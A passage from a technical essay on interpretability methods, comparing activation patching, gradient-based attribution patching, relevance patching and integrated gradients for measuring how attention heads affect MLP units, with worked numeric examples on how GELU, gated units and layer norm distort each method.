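A replacement can also put the model in a state that no text would produce, and the later components' response may then be poor evidence of how they normally work. This is the usual objection to replacing a signal with zero. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared replacing outputs with zero and replacing them with their average when cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. With zero, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

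Contrasting prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Both original states are on the edge of the disc, but the combination is 1.41 from the centre, well outside it. They prove that the same thing eventually happens with almost any shape. A patched stream combines states in the same way, with one head's vector from one prompt and everything else from another.

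Freezing isolates the direct path but adds an inconsistency of its own. In the worked example, M still writes 1 after head A's output goes to zero, although M would write nothing in any real run where A wrote nothing.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless if the next computation doesn't respond to it, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. On this view, measuring the unit itself is safer than measuring the model's output. A unit reads a single direction of the stream, so an unnatural component in any other direction affects it only through the normaliser. If the change is carried forward to the output, every later layer could respond to the unnatural component. Patching estimates also include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, as shown in work by Vaidyanathan and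 colleagues cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

### From heads to MLP layers to units in GPT-2 small

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) is the best-known early study to follow a signal from heads into MLP layers and then to single units. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the incorrect two-digit endings from that of the correct ones, and it scored 81.7 per cent on 10,000 sentences. As the baseline for replacing signals, they used the same sentences with the first year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which produces an error large enough to see easily.

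They ran the patching experiments on 490 sentences, with 144 heads and 12 MLP layers as candidates. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they treated each MLP layer as a separate step on a path. They first patched each candidate's direct path to the output and found that MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 1 in layer 9 mattered most. They then patched each candidate's path into each of these MLP layers to find the heads that bring the first year to them. MLP layers 10 and 11 relied mainly on earlier MLP layers. MLP layer 9 relied on head 1 in layer 9, which Dunefsky and colleagues later connected to transcoder features in layer 10. MLP layer 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

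When every path in the circuit received the original sentences and the rest of the model received the 01 sentences, the score was 72.7 per cent, about nine-tenths of the original. When the inputs were swapped, the score fell to −36.6 per cent, which means the model gave wrong endings more probability than correct ones.

Finally, they patched the direct path from each of the 3,072 units in MLP layer 10 to the output. For most units, this had almost no effect. No single unit computed "greater than", because each one promotes a fixed set of years and its activation changes only how strongly it promotes them. Together, the ten most important units roughly produced the right pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper version.

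Hanna and colleagues patched heads into whole MLP layers, judging the result by the model's output, and patched units into the output. But they did not measure how much any head changes the activation of any of the important units. They could have done so with little extra work by recording these units' activations while replacing the heads. Their baseline also limits the result to heads that respond to the specific year that came first. A head that activates the same units whenever a sentence mentions a span of years would score zero.

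### Replacing the inputs of every unit at once

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, measured the units themselves, covering every unit in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each unit, they ranked all the earlier units and attention dimensions by the variance of each one's contribution to the unit's pre-activation across a large sample of text. An attention dimension is one entry of the vector that a head produces before its output matrix, so each head has several dozen. Knittel and Pfister then kept the highest-ranked inputs and replaced the direct contributions of all the others with their averages.

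With only 5 per cent of the inputs intact, the altered pre-activation still separated the tokens on which a unit was active (above 0.5) from the others. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random active case gets a higher value than a random inactive one, was above 0.9 in most layers (chance is 0.5). In each model's middle layer, keeping a random 25 per cent of the inputs gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. The layers just before the unit typically supplied a disproportionate share of the highest-ranked inputs, though some other layers also supplied inputs to units throughout the model. In GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B, almost none of the highest-ranked inputs came from the first attention layer.

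A unit therefore seems to depend on a small share of the inputs it could read, which would help anyone trying to list the heads that activate it. But Knittel and Pfister froze the normaliser and did not let the changes spread through other layers, so their experiment amounts to direct linear decomposition with an average baseline. It tests how many terms of the sum one needs. They also note that it shows which inputs are sufficient, not which are necessary. Because they scored attention dimensions separately, their results don't show how many whole heads a unit relies on.

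### The cost in forward passes

Knittel and Pfister describe causal patching as often too computationally demanding for a whole model, but this depends on what one measures. If all other components are frozen and the unit's activation is the outcome, two runs per pair of prompts are enough for every head and every unit, because the effect of each replacement can be calculated from them with the formula for p′. If the MLP layers in between are recomputed, each head needs its own run. That run gives the new activations of all later units, so GPT-2 small needs 144 runs in addition to the first two.

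Measuring the effect on the model's prediction through each unit takes far more runs, because every head-unit pair needs a separate final run. GPT-2 small has 3,072 units in each of its 12 MLP layers, which gives about 2.9 million head-unit pairs, counting only the heads that can reach each unit. Averaging over 200 pairs of prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, would take about 575 million runs. GPT-2 XL, with 25 heads and 6,400 units in each of its 48 layers, would need 188 million runs for a single pair of prompts.

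## How can gradients estimate the same effect more cheaply?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of patching without the hundreds of millions of runs that path patching can require. Nanda introduced the method under this name in *Attribution Patching*, after a project at Anthropic. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017) had already suggested the same approximation.

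Let L be a number that measures the model's prediction, such as the difference between the logits of two names. As before, h is what a head wrote in the original run and h′ is the baseline. The gradient of L with respect to the head's output, ∇L, is a vector that gives the rate at which L changes as each entry of h changes. If L were a linear function of the head's output, these rates would hold all the way from h to h′. Attribution patching assumes that they do:

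L(h) − L(h′) ≈ (h − h′) · ∇L

The left side is the fall in L that activation patching measures. The right side is the attribution score, a first-order Taylor estimate of that fall.

Gradients take little compute because a backward pass works from the output towards the input, reusing the results for later layers to compute those for earlier ones. A single backward pass therefore gives ∇L for every head, MLP layer and unit at every position. The method also needs one forward run on each prompt to record h and h′.

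Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward runs, or about 30,000 times as much compute. The gap is larger for MLP units because models have many more units than heads. According to Kramár and colleagues, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of unit and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

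Unlike patching results, which need not add up, attribution scores within an attention layer also sum exactly. The layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and each head's score is the exact sum of the scores for each source token. Scores for heads in different layers can't be added this way, because part of the change in the later head's output may come from the earlier head.

### Scoring heads by their effect on one unit

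Nanda suggests that the measured quantity could also be a single unit's activation. For the direct path with the normaliser frozen, the chain rule gives

score = GELU′(p) × w · (h − h′) / s

where GELU′(p) is the slope of GELU at the unit's pre-activation. In the worked example the slope at 1.2 is 1.118, so head A scores 1.118 × 0.8 = 0.894.

A single backward pass from the unit gives a score for every earlier head. If the gradient flows through the layers in between, the scores estimate total effects and include heads at earlier positions. If the gradient is blocked at those layers, the scores estimate direct effects.

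Arora and colleagues use gradients like this to measure connections between pairs of units. They block the gradient at the MLP layers in between and call the result a direct effect, although the gradient can still pass through attention heads. Wang and colleagues use "direct" in the opposite sense, because they froze the heads and let the MLP layers recompute.

How much gradients save depends on the question. These are the costs for GPT-2 small with one pair of prompts:

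| Effect of every head on | Patching | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit's activation, direct path only | 2 runs | 2 runs |
| One unit's activation, all paths | up to 146 runs | 2 runs, 1 backward pass |
| All 36,864 units' activations, all paths | 146 runs | 2 runs, 36,864 backward passes |
| The prediction, through each unit separately | about 2.9 million runs | 2 runs, 1 backward pass |

Gradients have no advantage for direct effects on activations, because computing the exact effect takes no more compute than estimating it. For total effects on activations, each patched run measures one head's effect on all units, while each backward pass estimates all heads' effects on one unit. Gradients therefore save compute only for up to about 70 units, though this limit is higher if one wants to patch each head separately at each position. They save much more when the outcome is the model's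 prediction.

### Edge attribution patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method from components to the connections between them, called edges. Patching an edge is path patching along one direct connection. A component's input is the sum of the signals arriving along its edges, so a change in any of these signals has the same effect as an equal change in the input. All edges into a component can therefore use the same gradient, taken with respect to that component's input, and one backward pass computes this gradient for every component.

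Syed and colleagues treated whole MLP layers as receivers. Nanda points out that one can split a layer into units, each with its own input and output. If a is the unit's activation, the score of the edge from a head to a unit is then

edge score = [w · (h − h′) / s] × GELU′(p) × ∂L/∂a

The first factor is how much the head changes the unit's pre-activation. The second converts this into a change in activation, and the third converts that into a change in the prediction. After one backward pass, scoring all 2.9 million head-unit pairs in GPT-2 small takes only multiplication. Averaging over 200 pairs of prompts takes 400 forward runs and 200 backward passes instead of about 575 million runs.

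To extract a circuit, Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts and kept the highest-scoring edges. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative effects on different prompts from cancelling, but it also hides whether a head activates or suppresses a unit. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had worked out by hand, the method recovered those circuits better overall than ACDC, an automated method based on activation patching.

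The choice of L can make the method fail completely. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and patched predictions. This divergence can't be negative and is zero in the original run, so it is at its minimum there. Its gradient is therefore zero, and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific measures such as the logit difference.

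### When the three methods give the same number

Direct linear decomposition, path patching and gradients agree exactly under four conditions: the baseline is zero, the normaliser is frozen, only the direct path counts, and the target is the pre-activation of an ungated unit. To prove this, let x stand for whatever the head writes, with everything else fixed at its value from the original run. The pre-activation is then

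p(x) = w · (r − h + x) / s + b

- Direct linear decomposition gives the head's term in the sum, (w · h) / s.
- Path patching gives p(h) − p(0). All terms without the head cancel, which leaves (w · h) / s.
- The gradient of p with respect to x is w / s, whatever x is. Its dot product with h is (w · h) / s.

Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual value. They also give the same result, because the gradient is constant along that path.

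Any disagreement between the methods must therefore come from relaxing at least one of the conditions. The table relaxes them one at a time for head A in the worked example:

| Condition relaxed | Decomposition | Patching | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Normaliser live | 0.8 | 0.715 | 0.512 |
| Activation as target | not defined | 0.800 | 0.894 |
| Path through unit M included | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
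| Baseline of 1.5 instead of zero | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The 0.800 in the third row is a coincidence. Changing the baseline makes the methods give different results only because decomposition normally compares the head's output with zero. If one subtracts the baseline vector from the head's output before taking the dot product, decomposition also gives 0.2. Subtracting one run's contribution from another's doesn't generally work, because each run has its own normaliser.

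With the normaliser live, the gradient estimate also depends on the starting run. Head A's estimated effect is 0.512 when starting from the original run, and 0.913 when starting from the run in which A's direct signal is zero and estimating the effect of restoring it. Patching gives 0.715 whether the signal is removed or restored.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for what the estimate leaves out. The largest omitted term is usually ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured quantity. Computing this term for a given component takes one extra backward pass. In the example, it adds 0.184 to the estimate from the original run, giving 0.696, much closer to 0.715. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of this term to the first-order estimate, here 0.36, as a warning sign. A ratio near 1 means that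 the error may be as large as the estimate.

### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) change the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) still multiplies the change in a component's output by a vector from a backward pass, but the backward pass treats certain nonlinear factors as constants. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that distribute a model's output score backwards through the layers. Most of the rules aim at conservation, meaning that a layer's input scores add up to the same total as its output scores. The forward pass doesn't change, and each rule takes only a line or two of code to stop the gradient at a chosen point.

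With a **frozen normaliser**, the backward pass treats s as a constant. Ali, Schnake and colleagues proved in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) that multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input violates conservation at every layer norm. The input scores sum to almost zero, whatever the output scores are. In the worked example, the scores without freezing are 0.512 for head A, 0.256 for unit M and −0.768 for head B, which sum to zero. With freezing, they are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which sum to the pre-activation of 1.2.

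**Frozen gate of the activation function.** In GELU(p) = p × Φ(p), the factor Φ(p) acts as a gate. RelP holds this gate at its observed value, so the slope is Φ(p) instead of GELU′(p). A pre-activation of 1.2 then gets a score of 1.2 × 0.885 = 1.062, which is exactly the unit's activation. The ordinary gradient would give 1.2 × 1.118 = 1.342. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) derived the same rule for SiLU, where the gate is the logistic sigmoid.

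**Frozen attention weights.** A source token affects a head's output through both the content the head copies and the attention weights. Ali and colleagues showed that the effect through the weights breaks conservation when the attention scores and the copied content vary together. Freezing the weights restores conservation, but a component that only changes where a head attends then scores zero, as in the split by source token. The rule makes no difference on the direct path from a head to a unit, because that path doesn't pass through another head. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues list this rule but didn't use it in their experiments, whereas Arora and colleagues did, so results labelled "RelP" can come from different sets of rules.

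**Half rule for gated units.** A gated unit multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Even with the sigmoid frozen, the ordinary gradient attributes the full product to each reading, so the attributions sum to twice the activation. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient at the multiplication. Freezing one of the two readings would also make the attributions sum to the activation, but *MambaLRP* reports that the half rule worked better in tests.

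A rule that satisfies conservation can still mispredict the effect of an intervention. Suppose, leaving the sigmoid aside, that the two readings are 2 and 3, so the activation is 6. If a head supplied all of the first reading and none of the second, removing it would lower the activation by 6. The half rule gives this head a score of 3, while the ordinary gradient correctly gives 6. If the head supplied all of both readings, removing it would still lower the activation by 6, but now the half rule is correct and the ordinary gradient gives 12.

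Biases are an exception to conservation, because they contribute to the output but aren't part of any input. In the worked example, letting the gradient pass through M gives head A a score of 1.6, more than the whole pre-activation. The difference of −0.4 comes from the 1 that M subtracts before its ReLU.

### A linear stand-in for one input

Freezing the normalisers, activation gates and attention weights in effect replaces the model with a simpler one. If the MLP units are ordinary, this simpler model is linear apart from its biases. Gated units still contain a product, which the half rule handles in the backward pass. Arora and colleagues call the simpler model a replacement model. It gives the same output as the real model on the input used to build it, but its gradients are different, and the frozen values would change with another input.

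RelP therefore isn't a Taylor estimate, and it needn't become accurate as the replacement gets smaller. The worked example shows this for head A's direct effect on the unit's activation, with everything live in the actual intervention and in the ordinary gradient:

| Change to head A's first coordinate | Actual fall | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1.9 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
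| From 2 to 0 | 0.729 | 0.572 | 0.708 |

The ordinary gradient is better for the small change and RelP is better for the large one. RelP's advantage in the second row comes partly from errors that cancel. Freezing the normaliser overstates the effect, and freezing the gate brings the estimate back down.

Nanda and Kramár et al. both recommend using gradient scores to decide which components to patch. Patching an unimportant component because it scored high only wastes a run, but an important component that scores low may never be tested. A few components can also account for most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error.

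Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* to study how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". They ranked MLP units with RelP, using a baseline of zero, and then tested the top units by replacing their activations. To link a unit at an earlier position to a head, they replaced the unit's activation twice, the second time holding fixed what the head received through its value matrix. If part of the effect disappeared the second time, they attributed that part to the route through the head. They classified units at the final position, which receive the heads' signals, by which interventions on heads affected them. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, 18 units and one head carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

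## How does the GELU nonlinearity distort each method?

When the normaliser is frozen, the baseline is zero and only the direct path is counted, the three methods give the same result for a unit's pre-activation. Their results for its activation can still differ widely, entirely because of GELU.

### The shape of GELU

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived the function from a unit that passes on its pre-activation p with probability Φ(p) and otherwise outputs zero. The unit's average output is p × Φ(p), which is GELU. This output is hard to split among heads because each head's contribution to p affects both the value being scaled and the scaling factor Φ(p).

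The slope has one term for each role:

GELU′(p) = Φ(p) + p × φ(p)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The term Φ(p) is the slope with the gate held fixed, and p × φ(p) comes from the gate changing with p.

| Pre-activation | GELU | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| −2 | −0.046 | −0.085 |
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
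| 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 |

GELU reaches its minimum at a pre-activation of about −0.75. Below that point the slope is negative, so a head that slightly raises the pre-activation lowers the activation. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) identifies GELU as the first term of p × Φ(p) + φ(p), a function that rises everywhere. Leaving out φ(p) makes the output zero when the input is zero, but also creates the minimum.

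GELU's dip below zero is shallow, and its output never differs from ReLU's by more than 0.17. Most of the large distortions therefore come from the threshold near zero, which both functions have. The dip mainly causes sign errors.

### When a large share has no effect

Direct linear decomposition works only up to the pre-activation because the GELU of a sum is not the sum of the GELUs. Suppose a unit has a bias of −2 and two heads each add 2. The pre-activation is 2 and the activation is 1.954. Applying GELU to the three terms separately and adding the results gives 3.863.

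The contributions to the pre-activation can still be a good guide to effects on the activation. If the pre-activation is positive both with and without a head, the head's effect on the activation is within 0.17 of its contribution. But if the pre-activation is negative in both cases, the effect is at most 0.17 in size, however large the contribution. Suppose a head makes by far the largest positive contribution to a unit, adding 5 and raising the pre-activation from −6 to −1. The activation falls from practically zero to −0.159.

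How well contributions and effects agree therefore depends on the prompts. They tend to agree on the strongly activating prompts that Neo and colleagues used. Knittel and Pfister's text sample also included tokens on which the unit was off, where even a large variation in a contribution may leave the activation unchanged.

On a single prompt, GELU mostly changes the size of the effects and not their order. Removing a head with a larger contribution usually lowers the unit's activation more, until the contribution is large enough that removing it switches the unit off. Beyond that point, the effect levels off. For example, if two heads contribute 3 and 10 to a unit whose pre-activation is 1, removing the first lowers the activation by 0.887 and removing the second lowers it by 0.841. The smaller contribution has the slightly larger effect here because GELU dips below zero at −2 but is almost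 zero at −9.

### Two heads and a threshold

The unit with a bias of −2 and two heads that each add 2 has three possible states:

| Heads present | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −0.046 |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1.954 |

Adding both heads raises the activation by exactly 2.000. How much of this is due to each head depends on the method:

| Method | Each head | Sum for both heads |
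|---|---|---|
| Remove one head when both are present | 1.954 | 3.909 |
| Add one head when neither is present | 0.046 | 0.091 |
| Gradient with both present | 2.170 | 4.341 |
| Gradient with neither present | −0.170 | −0.341 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Shapley values | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Frozen gate | 1.954 | 3.909 |

Patching applies GELU exactly, so its results contain no approximation error. Each head is necessary to activate the unit, since removing it lowers the activation by 1.954 and leaves the unit inactive, but neither head is sufficient alone. The same is true of the head that copies "Nobel" in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. The two removal effects sum to twice the activation because both include the part of the activation that requires both heads.

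The direction of this error is predictable. ReLU's slope never decreases as its input rises, and the same is true of GELU apart from small deviations. When several heads push a unit up, removing them one at a time therefore tends to overstate their joint effect, and adding them one at a time tends to understate it. The reverse holds for heads that push a unit down. Suppose the other components contribute 2 to a unit's pre-activation and two heads each subtract 4. Removing either head leaves the pre-activation at −2 and the unit still off, but removing both raises the activation to 1.954. Removing one head at a time would therefore not reveal that these heads keep the unit off.

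Extending the gradient to a head's whole signal causes errors. From the active state, the gradient overestimates the effect of removing a head by 11 per cent. From the state with neither head, the slope is negative, so the gradient predicts that adding a head will lower the activation by 0.170, but the activation rises by 0.046.

Using the unit's curvature to correct the gradient makes both estimates worse. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives GELU's second derivative as φ(p)(2 − p²), which is −0.108 at both 2 and −2. Including this term changes the estimated effect of removing a head from 2.170 to 2.386, which doubles the error, because the curvature changes sign between 2 and 0. Splitting the change into smaller steps, as Zhang and Wang propose for large perturbations, avoids this problem, and using four steps gives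 an estimate of 1.992.

When the outcome is the model's prediction, GELU's curvature at one unit is an even poorer guide. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the individual unit's, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting attribution patching with the unit's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change.

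Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average a head's effect over every possible order of adding the heads. In the example, a head adds 0.046 if it comes first and 1.954 if it comes second, so the average is 1.000. This is a fair way to divide a joint effect, but it doesn't predict the result of any single intervention.

Relevance patching freezes the gate Φ(p) at 0.977. Each head gets 2 × 0.977 = 1.954 and the bias gets −1.954, so the three scores sum to the activation. They measure what each term contributes given an open gate. The head scores match the effect of removing a head only by coincidence. With a bias of −1, removing a head would lower the activation by 2.155, but the frozen gate would give each head a score of 1.997.

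### Saturation when the unit is off

Gradients also fail through saturation, when the function is flat at the point where the gradient is taken but not everywhere between that point and the baseline. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) says this happens when a neuron is fully activated. That is true of older activation functions such as the sigmoid, which level off at both ends, but GELU levels off only at the lower end, and a strongly active unit has a slope close to 1.

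When a head switches a GELU unit off by saturating it, the head's gradient score is close to zero. Suppose the other components contribute 2 to the pre-activation and one head contributes −6. The pre-activation is then −4, where the slope is −0.0005, so the head's score is −6 × −0.0005 = 0.003. Without the head, the activation would be 1.954 instead of about 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method moves all inputs from the baseline to their actual values in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way. The score of input i is

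(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

where F is the measured quantity, x the actual input and x′ the baseline. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the saturation example, where only one head changes, it therefore receives its true effect of −1.955.

For one unit with a frozen normaliser, we can find the average slope without computing any gradients. It is the change in activation divided by the change in pre-activation:

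score = change in the head's contribution × [GELU(p) − GELU(p′)] / (p − p′)

In the two-head example, the activation rises by 2 while the pre-activation rises by 4, so the multiplier is 2/4 = 0.5 and each head gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. All heads share this multiplier, so when it is positive, integrated gradients rank heads in the same order as direct linear decomposition with the same baseline. The method corrects the size of the scores but can't show when a head mattered more than its share of the pre-activation change.

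Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example partly because the two heads contribute equally. If the bias were −3 and the heads added 4 and 1, integrated gradients would give them 1.567 and 0.392, while Shapley values would give them 1.423 and 0.536. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a starker case, the minimum of two inputs that both start at 0, with one rising to 1 and the other to 3. Integrated gradients attribute the whole change to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

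They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, derives the method from four other sets of conditions. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. In the two-head example, moving one head all the way before moving the other gives scores of 0.046 and 1.954. These also sum to 2, so completeness alone can't justify the equal split.

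### Carrying attention through an MLP layer

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) traced information from attention through the next MLP layer. They split the attention output by source token, summing over heads, and multiplied each token's part by the layer's input weights. At each unit, they used integrated gradients to divide the activation among the tokens. They then applied the output weights and measured the length of each token's resulting vector.

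Their baseline sets every term to zero, including the bias, which they count as another contributor. The path therefore starts at a pre-activation of zero, where GELU is zero, and the multiplier becomes GELU(p) / p, which equals Φ(p). Their method therefore gives exactly the frozen-gate answer. In the two-head example, it assigns 1.954 to each head and −1.954 to the bias. Integrated gradients give each head 1.000 only if the bias stays in place. Keeping it there is the more natural choice when asking about an intervention, because removing a head doesn't remove the bias.

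This also means they didn't need numerical integration, because the integral they approximated with a software library equals GELU(p) / p. They also tried Shapley values on a very small BERT model, with ten inputs of up to 15 tokens, and got similar results. The Shapley calculations took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token input, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients.

In GPT-2 and several BERT-type models, the MLP layers changed which source tokens contributed most. For example, the third MLP layer of GPT-2 increased the contribution of "rather" at the position of "than". The residual connection and the next layer norm then cancelled much of the change. Splitting the attention output by head instead of by token would work in the same way, but the analysis covers only one layer at a time. It also divides the activation among its inputs, but Kobayashi and colleagues didn't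 test whether removing an input changes the activation by its assigned share.

### From single units to whole circuits

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines integrated gradients with edge attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG. The method blends the token embeddings of the contrasting and original prompts in five steps, ending at the original. It runs the model on each blend, averages the gradients at the receiver's input, and multiplies the average by the difference in the sender's output between the two prompts. This takes about five times as long as edge attribution patching. EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even though the gradient of that divergence is zero in the original run.

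Five steps give only a rough average. If we move the two heads in the example from zero to their actual values in five steps, each head scores 1.234 instead of 1.000. With 20 steps, each scores 1.059. Blending the embeddings also departs from the theory, because a head's output may not move in a straight line when the embeddings do. The scores of individual edges therefore may not sum to the total change.

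EAP-IG was tested on six tasks in GPT-2 small by keeping the highest-scoring edges and replacing the signals on all other edges with those from the contrasting prompt. On every task, its circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from edge attribution patching did. The difference was largest for subject–verb agreement and for naming the category a word belongs to. On the task of naming the right person, both methods recovered only about 60 per cent of the original performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80 per cent.

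EAP-IG's scores correlated better with patching results and identified more of the top 50 or so edges, but its ranking of all edges was worse, so the improvement did not come from consistently smaller errors. Averaging the gradients from just the original and contrasting runs did about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. In the two-head example, that average is (2.170 − 0.170) / 2 = 1.000, which is exact because the two pre-activations, 2 and −2, are equally far from zero.

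In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argued that a straight path wastes steps in flat regions. For one edge in GPT-2 small, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP instead chooses each step by gradient descent, so that the model's output moves towards its output on the contrasting prompt. With 97.5 per cent of edges outside the circuit, EAP-GP scored 80.1 per cent for preserving behaviour on the name task, compared with 62.4 per cent for EAP-IG. On the later-year task, it scored 99.8 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent for EAP-IG, but it took almost five times as long to run.

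Flat regions are a problem for integrated gradients mainly when there are few steps. They don't in themselves make the method wrong, because the output hardly changes there. EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two endpoints, although its path isn't straight, so its scores lose the guarantee of completeness. Its better circuits are evidence that it selects useful edges, but they don't show that an edge's score is closer to the head's actual effect on a unit.

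Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, applied EAP-IG to two newer models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to find components that make the models overstate their confidence. They then replaced the outputs of the ten highest-scoring components at the final token. In Qwen, the effects of replacing one component at a time summed to about 20.3 on one dataset, but replacing all ten together had an effect of only 8.5. This is the same kind of overcounting as in the two-head example, although in a whole model it can also arise because one component feeds another. In Llama, several early MLP layers scored high but had no effect when replaced alone. Those layers may still matter at earlier positions, which the replacements didn't cover.

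### Gated units

Kobayashi and colleagues write that their decomposition also covers SwiGLU. But the shortcut GELU(p) / p works only for a function of a single sum, so it doesn't determine how to divide a SwiGLU unit's product between the unit's two readings.

Suppose head A supplies the whole gate reading of 2, and head B supplies the whole second reading of 3. The activation is SiLU(2) × 3 = 5.285.

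| Method | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head when both are present | 5.285 | 5.285 |
| Gradient with both present | 6.545 | 5.285 |
| Gradient with neither present | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.941 | 2.344 |
| Shapley values | 2.642 | 2.642 |
| Frozen sigmoid with the half rule | 2.642 | 2.642 |

The gradient is exact for head B because the activation is linear in the second reading. It is too high for head A because SiLU is curved. With neither head present, both gradients are zero. They correctly predict that adding either head alone has no effect, but they don't show that adding both would activate the unit. The half rule, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list for gated units, matches the Shapley values here because each head supplies only one reading.

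A head can also drive both the gate and up projections of a SwiGLU unit. *Dead Directions* (2026) derives that, near zero, the unit's output then grows with the square of its input, so halving the head's signal leaves about a quarter of the activation. Decomposing either projection alone would suggest that half remained.

Gating also makes sign errors more serious. In an ungated unit, the dip in GELU can reverse a head's effect by at most 0.17. In a gated unit, the second reading multiplies the dip in SiLU. If the gate reading is −1, SiLU returns −0.269, so a head that adds 3 to the second reading lowers the activation by 0.807, and one that adds 30 lowers it by 8.07. Patching the direct path handles these cases without a rule for dividing the product. It takes two dot products per head instead of one, then computes the new activation with the unit's own formula.

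## How does layer norm distort each method?

GELU acts on each unit separately, after the unit has added up its inputs. Layer norm acts one step earlier and affects every unit in an MLP layer at once, because they all read the same rescaled stream. In full, it computes

LN(r) = γ × (r − mean(r)) / s + β, with s = √(variance(r) + ε)

The mean and variance are those of the stream's entries, γ and β are the learned gain and bias, and ε is a tiny constant, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. In both layer norm and RMS norm, everything except the division by s folds exactly into the unit's weights and bias.

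With ε ignored, s is the length of the centred stream divided by √d, where d is its number of entries. Writing r for the centred stream from here on, the pre-activation is

p = √d × (w · r) / |r| + b = √d × |w| × cos θ + b

where θ is the angle between the stream and the unit's input weights. The pre-activation therefore depends on the stream's direction but not on its length, and doubling every component's output would leave it unchanged. In the worked example, d is 4 and w has length 1, so the pre-activation can never exceed 2, however much the heads write along the axis that the target unit reads.

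### The gradient through the normaliser

Differentiating p with respect to the stream gives

∂p/∂r = (1/s) × [w − ((w · r) / |r|²) r]

The term in brackets is the unit's input weights minus their component along the stream. A change parallel to the stream therefore has zero gradient. Nanda points out that for a change perpendicular to the stream, the gradient is the same as if the normaliser were constant.

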